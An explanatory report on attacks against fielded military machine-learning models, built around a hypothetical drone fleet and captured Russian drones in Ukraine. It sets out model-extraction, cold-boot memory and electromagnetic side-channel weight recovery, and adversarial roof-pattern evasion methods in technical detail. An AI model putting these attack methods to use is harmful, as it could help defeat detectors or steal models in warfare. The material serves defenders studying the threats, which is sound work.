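# Security of deployed machine-learning models: tampering, device capture and authorised lifetimes

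## What is a deployed model, and in what ways can it be attacked?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. In training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. The weights then determine how the model responds to new inputs. A deployed (or fielded) model is a trained model in operational use, together with the software and hardware that run it. One example is a vehicle detector on a reconnaissance drone, which marks trucks and tanks in camera images.

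A model on a drone, vehicle or field computer runs on or near the device that collects the data, which engineers call edge AI. Much of its military appeal is that it keeps working when the radio link fails, but an enemy may also be able to physically reach it. According to Microsoft's vendor guide *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026), attackers may have physical access to such devices, and a device out of contact cannot rely on live updates or on revocation, the withdrawal of a model's authorisation.

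This report uses an invented example throughout. An army owns 400 small reconnaissance drones, all carrying the same vehicle detector, and flies 40 sorties a day. It loses a drone on one sortie in 100, and the enemy recovers one in five of the lost drones with the model's files still readable. Together, these figures determine how often the enemy obtains a copy of the detector, which affects how long any version should stay in use.

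### From the laboratory to the field

On one of these drones, light falls on the camera's sensor, and an image signal processor corrects colour and noise and may compress the picture. Preprocessing code resizes the picture and turns it into the array of numbers the model takes as input. Runtime software runs the model on the drone's processor, and further code turns the resulting scores into boxes on an operator's screen. New weights and software arrive through an update channel, which may be a radio link or a technician with a cable.

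Engineers usually convert a model's weights after training, before loading them onto the drone. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes how they train the model on powerful machines and then shrink it for a small onboard computer. They often do this by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision (8-bit integers in place of 32-bit decimals, say). This may reduce accuracy a little, or a lot if something goes wrong during conversion. *AIPC* (2026), a paper on automating such conversions for Qualcomm's software, notes that conversion tools may rearrange the model's input array so that the original preprocessing no longer fits it. Quantization also depends on sample data for calibration, and accuracy can fall severely if those samples differ from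 what the device encounters in use.

Muthu (2026) argues in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* that many failures in the field have little to do with the model. For example, a camera pipeline may alter the images, a hot processor may slow down, or a driver mismatch may silently switch off the chip meant to do the arithmetic. Muthu works for Advantech, a maker of industrial computers, and reports no new experiments. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) ran the same model on several phones with nearly identical inputs, and 14–17% of the images were classified differently on at least one phone. Average accuracy was a poor guide to this divergence, because two phones can score equally well while failing on different images. The researchers traced much of the divergence to image compression and signal processing, and cut it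 by 75% by training the model further to tolerate such variation.

The processor alone seems to matter far less, at least for ordinary inputs. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) tested text classifiers from two model families. Changing only the device altered no label in 128 comparisons per family. Using 8-bit quantization on a fixed graphics processor altered one label in 192, for an input on which the original model had been close to undecided. An attacker can search for such inputs, however. Schlögl and colleagues, as summarised in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), built inputs near a model's decision boundary and got different labels for them on different processors. They tested unquantized models on desktop and server chips, so their results do not show whether the same happens on the ARM processors common in small devices.

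A laboratory approval therefore covers one combination of weights, preprocessing, runtime, processor, camera and settings. A new camera module on the drones could invalidate the test results even if every weight stayed the same. A new processor would probably change little, but only measurement can confirm that. For the model itself, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in five countries, calls for a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security whenever the model version changes.

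Two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, help identify which version of a model an approval covers. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so an inspector who knows the approved hash can recognise the approved file without comparing millions of numbers. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who swaps the file may also swap the hash recorded beside it. A digital signature guards against this because the approving authority produces it with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file. NSA advises owners to hash every release of a model and keep the hashes in a secure vault.

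Neither tool lets an inspector judge whether the model is any good. A signed model can still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. Quantization produces a new file, so the laboratory's signature on the original weights does not cover the file used in flight.

### Four properties to protect

Information security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. A deployed model needs a fourth property, authorised use. The military failures described below are all hypothetical.

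Confidentiality means that outsiders do not learn the model's weights, its structure or facts about its training data. The weights are expensive to replace because training them took computing power, data and research. A model can also reveal military information. For example, an enemy technician who finds the list of vehicle types that the drones' detector can label might notice that their own army's newest rocket launcher is missing from it.

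Integrity means that the model gives the outputs its owner approved it to give, without enemy interference. Puscas's *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a hypothetical case in which a third party gains access to an armed drone's classification model and subtly alters the data that separate "enemy" from "non-enemy". The drone then reports with high confidence that civilian buses are military vehicles, and operators working quickly approve the strike.

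Availability means that the owner gets answers in time. Any system can lose availability if it is jammed or crashes. Neural networks are also vulnerable to what Puscas describes as "sponge" inputs, which make a network use far more energy and computing time than usual. A drone that received such an input might finish analysing a road after the convoy had left it. Attacks on integrity can also reduce availability. In a second scenario in the same study, someone paints military insignia on civilian buses and other markings on the real targets. The operators recognise the deception and hold their fire, but then switch off the recognition software.

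Authorised use means that only people the owner permits run the model, and only for the purposes and period the owner approved. It fails if the enemy mounts a recovered detector on its own drone and uses it to hunt the army's trucks, which could work well wherever the two sides drive similar vehicles. The other three properties might still hold, because the enemy can run a sealed computer without reading the weights inside, and the army's remaining drones still work correctly.

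Official classifications only partly cover unauthorised use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on predictive models, such as detectors, into breaches of availability, integrity and privacy, and includes confidentiality under privacy. It adds a category for misuse only for generative models, which produce text or images. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) takes its definition of data security from the US intelligence agencies' lexicon, and that definition covers unauthorised use as well as unauthorised access, modification and destruction.

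### How close the enemy gets

NIST describes attackers of predictive models by six capabilities, including control of the training data, control of the model's parameters and the ability to submit queries. The list omits possession of the hardware because NIST leaves attacks on the platform to conventional cybersecurity. For a device that can come down in enemy territory, it is more useful to rank attackers by how close they can get to the device.

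| Enemy's access | What the enemy can do | Attack that this chiefly allows |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over what the sensor sees | Paint, cover or move objects in front of the camera | Evasion |
| Queries to the model | Submit chosen inputs and record the outputs | Extraction of a working copy |
| Remote access to the device | Read or change files through a network or the update channel | Tampering |
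| Possession of the device | Examine, run and alter the hardware at leisure | Reuse, and the other attacks as well |

Evasion means causing a model to err by changing what it senses, without changing the model itself. It requires the least access, because anyone on the ground below a drone can put something in its view, and even a tarpaulin may be enough. Researchers have concentrated on adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, calculated change that a person would overlook but that changes the model's answer. Puscas reports an experiment in which patches placed over aircraft in aerial images hid them from an automatic detector, but the experimenters did not test printed patches on a real aircraft. Attacks in the academic literature often lack such physical tests, and Smith and Ingram warn that they may fail under operational conditions.

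An enemy's chances improve with white-box access, which means knowledge of the model's structure and weights as opposed to seeing only its outputs. Someone who has both can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the model's answer, and can then search directly for a pattern that produces the wrong one. Someone who has neither must probe by trial and error, or design the pattern against a different model and hope that it carries over. (NIST uses "white-box" more strictly, to include knowledge of the training data, so by its definitions an enemy with a drone's weights but not its training images is a "gray-box" attacker. The pixel calculation needs only the structure and weights.)

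Extraction means recovering a model's weights, or building a copy that behaves like it. With queries alone the enemy goes for the copy. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, set the method out formally. The attacker sends inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to the target model $\mathcal{M}$, records the answers $\mathcal{M}(x_i)$, and trains a substitute $f'$ to reproduce them:

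$$\mathcal{M}' = \arg\min_{f'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f'(x_i), \mathcal{M}(x_i)\big)$$

The function $\ell$ measures how far apart the two answers are, and $N$ cannot exceed the number of queries that the attacker can pay for or make undetected. A commercial cloud model is exposed to such queries because it answers any paying customer and may attach confidence scores to its answers. To query a drone in flight, an enemy would have to stage scenes below it and somehow observe what it reported. For the fleet, queries therefore become a serious threat mainly once an enemy has captured a drone and can test it directly. The attacker may not even need queries at that point. Zhao and colleagues point out that edge devices also leak information through their timing, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions.

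Tampering is unauthorised change to a model, its surrounding software or its hardware. Much of it requires only remote access, and Smith and Ingram consider such cyber attacks often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker has that access. An intruder who can replace a file on the drone does not need to compute a pattern for the side of a truck. But remote access is hard to get when a drone flies with its radio mostly silent. It may be easier to break into the company that builds the drone, or poison the data from which the model learns, and let the army's own update channel deliver the result.

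Possession allows all of this on the captured drone, as well as reuse. The enemy does not control the other 399 drones and can still only influence what their cameras take in, which is the lowest level of access. Puscas relays a stronger warning that, where drones share code, seizing control of one could effectively mean seizing control of all. This would hold if the captured drone revealed a shared password or a flaw that the enemy could exploit by radio. A copy of the detector alone gives the enemy only white-box knowledge of a model that the whole fleet still uses.

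### Faults and drift

Many failures of fielded models involve no enemy action. A scratched lens, an overheated processor or a batch of mislabelled training images can each make a detector miss a tank, and the operator cannot tell from the miss alone whether an attack caused it. Puscas treats such unintended failures as safety risks, separate from attacks, and NIST leaves them out of its classification.

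Drift is even harder to distinguish from an attack. NSA defines it as a change over time in the statistical properties of the data reaching an operational system, so that they differ from those of the training data. Drift is normal and expected. Accuracy can drop when snow falls, the fighting moves from farmland into towns, or the enemy brings in a new type of truck, even though no weight has changed.

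The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change more likely indicates drift, while abrupt and dramatic change more likely indicates an attack. In war this is weak evidence. Snow can arrive overnight, and one of the agency's own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, is also abrupt. An enemy can also attack slowly. Sometimes drift and attack differ only in intent. If the enemy repaints its trucks for winter, the detector has drifted, but if it picks the paint to defeat the detector, that is evasion. A matching hash, computed on equipment that the inspector trusts, rules out altered weights, but somebody has to re-examine the images to choose among the other explanations.

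## What can an enemy learn from a captured device?

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three civilians. It was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, and Ukrainian officials believe it selected its final target without a pilot. According to their explanation in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station, and on the approach its software searched for an object it had been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. The drone hit a nearby wall and exploded.

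In the drone's wreckage, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the US chipmaker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, so they could examine the terrain images that the drone used to navigate and the code that specified which classes of object it would attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*, a Romanian account of the same investigation, lists petrol stations among those classes.

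Neither these outlets nor The Insider, which also covered the findings, reports that investigators recovered the weights. The weights may well have been there, since a drone that flies without a radio link has to carry its model on board, and an unencrypted computer would normally leave the model's file as readable as the code beside it. But an examiner can often read a list of target classes without opening the model, so the published findings do not show whether investigators recovered the weights.

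Outsiders could check only part of the account. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones, and the reporters photographed an Nvidia module inside each. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article. All these outlets rely on Ukrainian officials and investigators, as relayed by the New York Times, for the contents of the files. Other details fit the Ukrainian account. The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the six or so in the group transmitted radio signals. ZN.UA's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* adds that air-defence commanders first assumed the drones were autonomous because they had Nvidia modules and no antennas, and that later investigation confirmed this.

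### From parts lists to files

A year earlier, Ukraine's Defence Intelligence had published examinations of two other Russian drones, with much more about their parts than their software. One of the drones was the V2U, a small strike drone that Russia was using on the Sumy front. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) lists a Jetson Orin, a Sony image sensor and a single GPS module. The agency concluded from the single GPS module that Russia was probably moving away from satellite navigation, which Ukraine jams. It assumed that the drone instead compares its camera images with stored pictures of the ground. *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) adds that the pictures would be stored on a 128-gigabyte drive.

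The other was a Shahed drone of the new MS series, which Ukrainian forces shot down in June 2025. It carried an infrared camera and, again, a Jetson Orin. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) relays the finding that the computer compares camera images with "downloaded models" to select targets. Khrystoforov does not report which targets, or whether anyone extracted the models.

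A captured drone's files are stronger evidence of its purpose than its parts are. A camera and a fast processor show that the drone could recognise targets, but they could also be used only for navigation. The code reportedly found in Zaporizhzhia would be clearer evidence because it names what the drone was looking for.

Even a thorough examination of a captured drone may describe only one build, so an army that plans around it could be wrong about the next drone it faces. The V2U that Ukraine described in 2025 had a mobile-network modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which let a pilot steer it. But *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites Ukrainian analysis that found no components for operator control in intercepted V2Us. The examiners may have had different variants, since Long War Journal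 reports that Russia changed the design over time.

Repeated captures make the work easier because experience with one weapon helps with others that use the same computer. Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four families of Russian weapon, including a cruise missile. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist and adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, examined a Molniya that had a camera and computer but no control antenna. He noted that this arrangement had previously appeared only on the V2U, and TechRadar quotes him as saying that Russia uses the V2U to train its neural network. If he is right, files from one type of drone might describe software that also flies on another, though matching hardware alone does not establish that.

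### How good a copy the enemy gets

An enemy who can read the model's file gets the model itself. Other methods yield copies of varying quality, which affects what the enemy can do with them. *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four types of extraction, three of which it takes from earlier research.

| Type of extraction | What has to match the original | What the enemy would gain from the example army's detector |
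|---|---|---|
| Exact | The structure and every weight | The detector itself, including all its errors |
| Functionally equivalent | The output for every possible input | Identical behaviour, though the weights may differ |
| High-fidelity | The outputs on nearly all inputs of the kind the enemy cares about | A good stand-in for finding images that the detector gets wrong |
| Task-accuracy | Only the overall rate of correct answers | A useful detector for the enemy's own drones, but a poor guide to the army's |

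Two models can be functionally equivalent without being exact copies. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the model's answers. For most purposes, a functionally equivalent model would be as useful to an enemy as an exact copy.

The gap between fidelity and task accuracy matters much more. Take a simple model $\mathcal{M}$ that gives one label per image, and a copy $\mathcal{M}'$. For images $x$ with correct labels $y$, drawn from the conditions $D$ that interest the enemy:

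$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{M}'(x) = \mathcal{M}(x)\big], \qquad \text{task accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[\mathcal{M}'(x) = y\big]$$

A high-fidelity copy reproduces the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. A copy can be as accurate as the original without doing this. If each is right on 90% of images but they fail on different ones, they disagree on 20% of images, and the enemy learns nothing about the original's failures from the copy's.

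Querying a model usually produces one of the two looser kinds of copy. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, report that attackers can reconstruct object detectors for self-driving cars this way, and that they need fewer queries if they use each round of answers to choose the next inputs. An enemy with a working drone in a laboratory can keep querying its model, limited only by time and the life of the hardware.

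### Recovering weights from a locked device

The example army assumes that the enemy recovers one in five lost drones with readable files. Some of the others burn or sink. Some may reach the enemy intact but with encrypted files, and laboratory methods could raise the one-in-five share by making some of these files readable.

One such method copies the model from the computer's working memory. Encryption protects the stored file, but the computer has to decrypt the model into memory before running it, and memory chips keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, or for longer when they are cold. Won and colleagues tested the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, which was feeding models to an Intel accelerator. They chilled the Pi's memory, restarted the machine with their own software and copied what remained. They recovered the model's full structure, and only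 0.04% of the recovered weight data was wrong. Across six models, the copies lost less than 0.5% of the originals' accuracy, which the researchers class as high-fidelity extraction. They put the cost of the equipment at under $10.

The team recovered 99.96% of the memory contents at −30 °C and 99% at −20 °C, but only 62% at −10 °C. Repeating the process five times hardly helped, because the errors tended to fall in the same places. At the higher error rates reported in earlier studies, a recovered model could lose as much as 70% of its accuracy. The team then repaired such models with knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and reduced the accuracy loss to below 10% without the original training data.

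*DeepFreeze* is now five years old, and its target was simpler than a Jetson. Its attack also depends on conditions that a captured drone may not meet. When a drone crashes and loses power, its memory usually goes blank long before anyone reaches it. The enemy would need a computer that is still running, or one that can be restarted and then decrypts the model without any secret from outside. The computer must also run the enemy's software at start-up, which better-protected hardware may prevent. Intel advised the researchers to use secure hardware enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, but *DeepFreeze* points out that cheap computers may not have them.

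An attacker can also recover a model's weights without reading the memory, by measuring the weak electromagnetic signals the processor gives off, which vary with the numbers it handles. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used this method to recover weights from two Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. The paper is especially relevant to the Russian drones, although press reports on the wreckage mention only a Jetson Orin, without the exact version.

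The attack works because a chip cannot add up a large weighted sum in one step. It multiplies an input $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds the product to a running total, and moves on to the next pair:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

Suppose the attacker knows the previous total $s_{j-1}$ and the input $x_j$, so that only the weight $w_j$ is unknown. For each value the weight might have, the attacker computes the new total and predicts the signal's strength, for example from the number of binary digits that change when the new total replaces the old one. The attacker repeats this over many runs with different inputs and compares the predictions with the recorded signals. The candidate whose predictions match the recordings most closely is probably the true weight. The attacker can then use it to calculate the new total and move on to the next weight.

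On the Jetson Nano, the team stored weights as 16-bit numbers and searched for values between −5 and 5, where most trained weights fall. That left about 35,000 candidates for each weight. Collecting the recordings took 10 days, and aligning them took another day or two. No parameter needed more than 20 million recordings. The team extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, a well-known image classifier.

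The whole network has millions of parameters, so this was a small fraction of the model. Once the recordings were aligned, each weight took about six minutes to compute. At that rate, five million weights would take about 57 years if computed one at a time, or three weeks if the enemy could compute a thousand at a time. Horvath and colleagues did not demonstrate a full extraction, which they judged to be beyond their own resources but within those of a well-funded company or state.

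Recording the Orin Nano was quicker, taking about a day, but recovering all its weights was harder. Each weight was an 8-bit integer with only 256 possible values, but the chip multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the results in a single instruction. In the deeper layers, an attacker therefore has to guess four weights together, from more than four billion combinations. The team recovered 316 weights from the first layer and stopped there. Inputs that set three of the four products to zero would remove this difficulty, but the team had not yet established whether an attacker can construct such inputs for deep layers.

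The researchers also assume that the attacker knows the model's structure, owns an identical computer to practise on, and can open the captured one and hold a probe beside the chip. The computer is easy to get, since versions of the Jetson Orin start at $249. The structure may also be easy to learn if the developers started from a public model, and CSIS reports that Russian developers adapt Western and Chinese open models for wartime applications. Controlling the inputs may be harder, because the attacker has to know the exact numbers that reach the model, and on a real drone the camera and preprocessing code alter the picture first. The experiment used random weights in a network that the researchers had set up themselves.

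A newer survey, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), describes more complete extractions from other kinds of chip. One attack, NNLeak, recovered full models from AI accelerators by analysing their power consumption. Other studies reconstructed input images from the power use of reprogrammable chips. These signals exist only while the chip is working, so an enemy with a captured drone could recover images that it shows to the drone, but not those from an earlier flight unless the drone had stored them. The survey also says that *BarraCUDA* accurately reconstructed a model's parameters, which is fair for the layers it attacked but could mislead readers into thinking that it recovered the whole model.

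If the account of the 2026 Zaporizhzhia findings is accurate, investigators could read the files directly, without chilling the memory or using a probe. An enemy will presumably try the file system before attempting laboratory attacks, so unencrypted storage is a more urgent problem than electromagnetic signals.

### What the weights give away

Some of the most useful information on a captured drone lies outside the model. Stored terrain images show which areas the drone could navigate, and may indicate its route. A list of target classes shows what its software can look for. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. They needed to know or guess that the drones look for such tanks, but they did not need the model's weights.

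The enemy can learn most from captured weights about the detector's blind spots, because it can find these by experiment. It can photograph its own vehicles from the air, in woods and in snow, under nets and in the open, and run the pictures through the detector. If the detector misses a truck nine times in ten under one of these conditions, the truck is well hidden there. The enemy could then use the result against the drones still flying, provided that they carry the same version and that the tests used the original preprocessing and settings. A copy that matches only the original's task accuracy would be a poor substitute, because it may fail on different images.

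Target priorities are harder to infer. A detector may give a tank a higher score than a truck because its training set contained more pictures of tanks, or because tanks are easier to recognise. A separate program or a human operator may decide what to strike first. A drone's behaviour can also be ambiguous. Beskrestnov reported that in May 2025 seven V2Us attacked vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market in the village of Velykyi Burluk. Long War Journal offers two explanations, assuming that the targets were civilian and that the drones chose them without an operator. The software may have been unable to tell civilian from military targets, or its developers may have set it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets. An examiner with the model could test how well it separates the two kinds of vehicle, but would need the targeting code or the mission settings to learn whether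 the developers wanted it to do so.

Training data are harder still to recover. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that models can retain parts of their training data, especially if they overfit (learn particular examples too closely) or if developers fine-tune them on small, sensitive datasets. An attacker may then be able to test whether a particular record was in the training set (membership inference) or reconstruct something resembling the data (model inversion). In the example, a successful membership test might confirm that the army had obtained a certain photograph of an enemy base, but the enemy would need that photograph, or a close match, to run the test.

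A detector trained on a large and varied collection should reveal much less about any one image. Local retraining could raise the risk. CSIS describes Mushtra-E, a Russian system that retrains drone detection models on images from the user's own aircraft. If the local dataset is small, the retrained model is more likely to memorise images from it. An enemy who captured the model might then learn something about where the unit had been flying, although CSIS does not report that anyone has done this.

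Analysts also infer training data from a model's performance, without access to its weights. Russia's Lancet drone can reportedly hit vulnerable points on many kinds of vehicle, which CSIS takes as an implicit sign that its maker has extensive pictures of Ukrainian and Western equipment. This inference is reasonable but assumes that the software did the aiming. In the same study, Ukrainian specialists doubt that the drone guided itself in one publicised attack on a moving boat, because its flight path looked more like a human pilot's. An examiner with the model itself could test how well it recognises a vehicle, but the results would not show where the training pictures came from.

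### The law on captured models

The law does little to stop this. Samuel White, a military-law researcher at UNSW Canberra, writes in the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (August 2026) that an army may generally take enemy military property that contributes to military operations. Scholars disagree about why. Some still treat "war booty" as a separate legal doctrine, while others hold that modern humanitarian law permits such seizures out of military necessity. Either way, the 1907 Hague Regulations distinguish military property from protected private property, and their Article 53 recognises the seizure of movable state property that can support military operations.

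White sees little reason to treat a drone's software differently from its airframe, since both are part of a military objective. On his reading, an army that is allowed to dismantle a captured radar to learn how it works is also allowed to extract and reverse-engineer a captured model. States have long reverse-engineered captured cipher machines, aircraft and missiles.

White then argues that the captor of a model gains learning as well as property, because the model's parameters hold experience that the original owner built up over years. A captured tank remains recognisably the same tank after repairs, but a captor can retrain a model on new data, adapt it to other terrain or install it in an unrelated weapon, so its military value may even grow after capture.

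This is partly right for a drone's vehicle detector. Its weights condense the work of collecting and labelling a large set of images, so a captor who starts from them may need far less data of its own. But the captor needs a usable copy, which 9,564 parameters out of millions would not provide. The weights also omit much of what an institution knows, such as why its engineers rejected an earlier design or which test results they distrusted. White himself notes that a captured platform may hold only a fraction of a system's capability if the rest runs on remote servers, and that an enemy who seized the servers could obtain many models without capturing any weapons.

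Retraining may also create a legal duty for the captor. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review whether using a new weapon would break international law. White leaves open whether a heavily retrained model counts as a new weapon, but points out that the original owner's review would offer little guidance once the model has been retrained on different data or moved to a different weapon.

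## How does one captured model help an enemy deceive the others?

An enemy with a captured copy of the detector can work out beforehand which changes to a scene are likely to deceive the army's other 399 drones.

### Evasion as a calculation

In evasion, the attacker looks for the change to an input that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible, within some limit on the size of the change:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \text{loss}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

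Here $x$ is the original image, as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. The model is $f$, and $\delta$ lists the change to each pixel, so $f(x+\delta)$ is the model's answer to the altered image. The loss is a number that grows as the answer gets further from $y$. An attacker raises the loss by changing the image, without touching the weights that training adjusts to lower it. The size of the change, $\|\delta\|$, is here the largest change to any single pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it.

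Take a toy classifier that looks at four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It computes a score $s = w \cdot x + b$ and answers "vehicle" if the score is positive. Let the weights be $w = (2, -1, 1, -2)$ and the constant $b = -0.4$. For the image $x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3)$:

$$s = 1.2 - 0.4 + 0.7 - 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.5$$

The classifier correctly answers "vehicle". Now let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.1. To lower the score, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, which gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4)$:

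$$s = 1.0 - 0.5 + 0.6 - 0.8 - 0.4 = -0.1$$

The answer is now "not a vehicle". A common loss for a true vehicle, $\log(1+e^{-s})$, has risen from 0.47 to 0.74.

The attacker needed the weights to know which way to move each pixel. There are 16 ways to move four pixels up or down by 0.1, and only one changes the answer. The advantage of knowing the weights grows with the number of pixels. If 10,000 pixels each have a weight of 1 or −1 and may change by only 0.01, the right directions shift the score by 100, while random directions typically shift it by about 1.

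A neural network behaves almost linearly over very small changes to its input. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens and takes the place of $w$ in the toy example. The attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

### From pixels to a printed pattern

Nobody on the ground can edit the pixels in a drone's camera, but an enemy can print a pattern and fix it to a truck's roof. The pattern can be conspicuous, but it has to fit on the roof, use colours that a printer can reproduce, and work while the drone moves.

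The toy classifier shows why movement is a problem. If the same four changes shift one pixel to the side, with the last change wrapping round to the first pixel, they raise the score from 0.5 to 1.1, so the pattern that hid the vehicle now makes it easier to detect.

Attackers therefore choose the pattern that works best on average:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\text{loss}\big(f(t(x,p)),\, y\big)\big]$$

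Here $p$ is the pattern, $t$ is one set of conditions, such as a distance, angle, light level and printing error, and $T$ is the range of conditions the attacker expects. The resulting image is $t(x,p)$. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation, and approximate the average by sampling many conditions. But if the two positions in the toy example are equally likely, the best single pattern lowers the average score by only 0.1, and the classifier still finds the vehicle in both.

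In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested square decals, 2 metres wide, on vehicle roofs in a simulated city. The decals were designed to fool SegFormer-B0, a network that labels every pixel of an image. When each of 24 overhead views had its own decal, the network missed all 24 vehicles. A single decal for all vehicles and views hid 14 of the 24. That number fell to 10 when the researchers also required the design to look plausible and its colours and detail to survive printing and being photographed from altitude.

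### Tests on real cars and models

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative outdoor test. The researchers had full access to YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, which they had retrained on overhead images of cars. They fixed printed patterns of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres to the roofs of three cars, then filmed the cars from 40 metres up in a building and from a drone at 60 metres. In the street below the building, the detector's confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its level without the patterns. In the car park below the drone, it fell to 21% for a blue car and 51% for a grey one, but only to 75% for a white one.

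Lowering a detector's confidence does not always hide a car. If a detector normally gives a car a confidence score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, a fall to 75% of the normal score leaves about 0.68, so the car stays on the operator's screen. The team also designed each pattern on photographs of the street or car park where they would use it, and did not film cars carrying random patterns for comparison. In their digital tests, random roof patterns cut confidence by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, while optimised ones cut it by 71% and 88%.

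*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats the 2021 outdoor figures, so it is not a second field test. In its new digital results, optimised roof patterns cut the detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed vehicles and false alarms, from 56% to 6%. Random patterns cut it to 20%, over 70% of the drop the optimised patterns produced.

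The placement of a pattern also affects how well it works. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) put patterns around a target, leaving the target uncovered, and report that the effect carried over from one aerial detector to another. Du and colleagues found that strips on the ground worked better than patterns on a car's roof in digital tests but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb how the strips line up with the car, while a roof pattern moves with the car.

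Many recent tests use model cars. *R-PGA* (2026) compares six computed camouflage designs on a 1:24 model, again with YOLOv3 as the detector. Average precision was 0.91 for the car's original finish and 0.28 for the best design. Light strongly affected some of the other designs, one of which lowered the score to 0.23 in normal light but only to 0.82 in low light. The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a full-size car, which is much closer than a reconnaissance drone would normally fly. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports tests at the same scale, also with patterns designed on YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. For *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), researchers projected images onto 3D-printed cars in near darkness and took too few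 photographs for a reliable score.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their decals and photographed them on die-cast vehicles. They detected no effect, but the test was so small that the true success rate could have been as high as 13.3%. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test can't show whether the decals work as predicted or do nothing. None of the tests described here used military vehicles in the field. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on detecting poisoned military models, calls for large military datasets that include physical patches in operational settings.

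### How much the captured copy adds

Without the weights, an attacker needs many queries to design a pattern. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries per image to make an image classifier give a label of their choice, and millions when they could see only the labels and not the scores. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient, and may need only a few dozen steps. This difference is decisive against drones in flight, but matters much less once the enemy has a captured drone on a workbench. If the enemy could feed it images and read its scores, a drone that processed 25 images a second would get through 11,550 queries in under eight minutes, even if the enemy could not read its weights. A printed pattern that has to work under many conditions would take more queries.

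Patterns designed on a substitute model do not transfer predictably to others. Shrestha and colleagues designed a decal using the weights of only two models, then tested it on eleven, including those two. The table shows the share of vehicles that a model detected in the clean image but missed once the decal was on the roof. The ordinary decal was the same size but had an unoptimised design.

| Model | Type | Attackers used its weights? | Lost with optimised decal | Lost with ordinary decal |
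|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | Labels pixels | No | 76.8% | 17.3% |
| FCN | Labels pixels | No | 19.3% | 1.2% |
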